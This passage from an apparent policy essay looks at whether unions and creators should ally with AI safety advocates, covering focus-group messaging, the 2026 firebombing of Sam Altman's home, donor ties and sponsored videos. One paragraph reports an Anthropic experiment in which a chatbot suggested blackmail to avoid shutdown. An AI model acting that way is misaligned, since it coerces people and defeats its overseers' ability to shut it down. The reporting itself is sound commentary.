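Creators have their own reasons to avoid saying that audiences don't want AI-made work. In its statement, SAG-AFTRA also complained that the AI actress Tilly Norwood would put actors out of work, which is much less likely if nobody will watch her. A novelist who testifies that no reader would want an AI novel weakens the claim of market harm that Judge Chhabria thought could win authors' copyright cases. Creators and safety advocates could both honestly say that AI is already good enough to undercut people who do better work, and that the companies building it can't reliably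 control it.

Some evidence suggests that listeners will accept this combination. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts that began with jobs, children and data centers, then moved to catastrophe. The claim that AI makes people dumber did poorly, because users didn't think it had made them dumber. The claim that AI is "dehumanizing," which is closer to Cave's complaint, did much better. Creators can use that claim to object to what AI does to culture without denying that AI works.

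### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he threatened to burn the building down and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a document listing AI executives' names and addresses. According to Fortune (2026), the document also warned that AI would cause human extinction.

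Moreno-Gama faces federal and local charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said in July that he had acute psychosis and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the district attorney called the attack "targeted," while the defense blamed a mental health crisis and denied that Moreno-Gama wanted to hurt anyone.

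Advocacy groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI," according to Fortune (2026). The protest group PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It said that moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message, and that he had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. Another group, Stop AI, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after someone told him it would.

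Many strangers online were delighted by the attack. Some joked about the cocktail, asked where to donate to a bail fund or demanded the suspect's release. These commenters aren't a representative sample of the public, so their posts don't show how many Americans approved. But Transformer reported that people close to AI safety condemned the attack, while many of the jokes came from outsiders. The journalist Brian Merchant thought the attack appealed to people who see AI's billionaires as unaccountable. McCoy wants to organize around the same resentment, so a coalition like his would need to be as strict with its angriest supporters as PauseAI says it is with its own. Fortune also reported a shooting at the home of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data center, a dispute unrelated to extinction.

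OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers." Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI safety groups, argued that apocalyptic talk can radicalize anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want a pause with people who want to destroy technology (Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

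Lubrano's distinction is right, and a warning doesn't become false because a violent person believed it. Weiss-Blatt still has a practical point, since a group that tells millions of people they may all die soon will reach some who are unwell. PauseAI replies that peaceful campaigns give frightened people something better to do. That is plausible, but one attack can't show whether such campaigns prevent more violence than they inspire.

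The association could hurt unions' reputations even though they had nothing to do with the attack. Goldman notes that the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder, and the institute also organized the declaration that SAG-AFTRA and the teachers' federation signed. A hostile advertisement could therefore unfairly link either union to the suspect through the institute and PauseAI.

A radical wing doesn't always damage its moderate allies. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* compared 2,573 British adults who read news articles about disruptive protests with 649 who read none. Reading the articles had mostly positive effects on environmental attitudes and made the issue more prominent in people's minds. But there is little reason to expect a firebombing to have the same effects as these protests.

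### Why the Center for AI Safety dropped Sherman

The Center for AI Safety had faced the problem of violent language before the attack. It hired John Sherman to turn AI risk into a "kitchen-table conversation" and serve as its national spokesman. In the center's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, Sherman said extinction meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered." The center published that statement, so it can't have objected to blunt language in general, but it dropped him over his talk of burning down laboratories.

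Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about the decision. The user dirk called it capitulation to a pressure campaign and said it made the critics look right. Another commenter replied that public speakers have to think about listeners who are emotionally unwell. A third thought that people should make statements like Sherman's, but perhaps not while working for an organization that needs allies.

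In November 2025, OpenAI told headquarters staff to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI says it removed both its founders that year.

The center was probably right to part with Sherman, especially if it wanted union partners. Unions are trying to recruit people who work in laboratories, and a union officer would find it hard to defend an ally who talks about burning down her members' offices.

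In June 2026, the Center for AI Safety (2026) chose Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Meta and the trading company Robinhood, to lead its public engagement. She is a safer choice, though a union audience might have trusted a television producer from Baltimore more readily than someone from Meta.

### Donors and paid influencers

Unions and creators also become associated with the safety advocates' donors. Some of those donors are linked to effective altruism (EA), which is unpopular with many of the politicians unions work with. A former Biden official told Politico that on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil."

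Two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. The industry's super PACs say "doomers" promote rules that would favor Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, and Marc Andreessen complains of "unaccountable dark money." These men have obvious interests of their own, but a union leader may still have to explain why she is working with people whose donors helped start a company she criticizes. She could point out that safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October. The teachers' federation would have a harder time making that argument because Anthropic helps fund its training program.

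The attacks mostly target safety groups and their donors. Industry groups may not want to insult unions whose members build their data centers. If so, partnering with unions might give advocates some protection.

Paid videos raise a different problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for online video creators, required 60 percent of their output during the program to be about AI's effects on society.

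There is nothing wrong with disclosed sponsorship, and AI's supporters pay for publicity too. But creators depend on audiences believing that they mean what they say. Hank Green, whose science channel made a sponsored video with ControlAI, said that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us." The sponsorship evidently didn't buy his opinion, but this also means that viewers can't treat a sponsored video as evidence of what its presenter believes.

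Some popular AI safety videos might embarrass a writers' union. Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. It flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder," based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail may be accurate, but screenwriters and journalists who complain about AI slop may not want to be associated with that way of attracting viewers.

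### Can unions and creators make advocates more credible?

AI safety advocates look like an isolated elite to many people. Transformer describes the crowd at the March protest in San Francisco as mostly men and nearly all white, with signs that few outsiders would understand. In an earlier survey, 17 prominent AI safety experts named excessive theory and insularity among the field's biggest mistakes. Such a protest would look different if nurses, teachers and actors joined it.

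It is harder to say whether they would change anyone's mind. In the first round of Engagious focus groups, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second round replaced those warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, and participants then found catastrophe much more plausible. Engagious changed other parts of the script too, and focus groups are small, so the result only suggests that technology executives are poor messengers for conservatives. A teachers' union president might be no better, and a real incident may persuade people more than any spokesperson.

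The most persuasive partners may be those with a reason to disagree, though they are also the hardest to recruit. The political scientists Matthew Baum and Tim Groeling found in 2009 that people gave more weight to politicians who spoke against their own party's interests. By the same logic, support for SB 1047 from the Iron Workers, who gain from data center construction, should count for more than support from a safety nonprofit. Having just quit Anthropic may also have helped Coxon's warning, which received 142 million views on X.

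Unions could also argue for curbing billionaires' power over technology more credibly than a nonprofit with a billionaire donor, because their funding comes from members' dues. *UK Compass*, a British voter survey, found that "reining in billionaire tech power" was the only way of presenting AI regulation that united Green voters with those of Reform, Nigel Farage's party.

Unions need the advocates' reputation less than the advocates need theirs. Gallup found in 2025 that 68 percent of Americans approved of labor unions. But most people have probably never heard of the Center for AI Safety. Unions are therefore in a good position to set conditions before they join, such as full disclosure of donors and a say in who speaks for the coalition.
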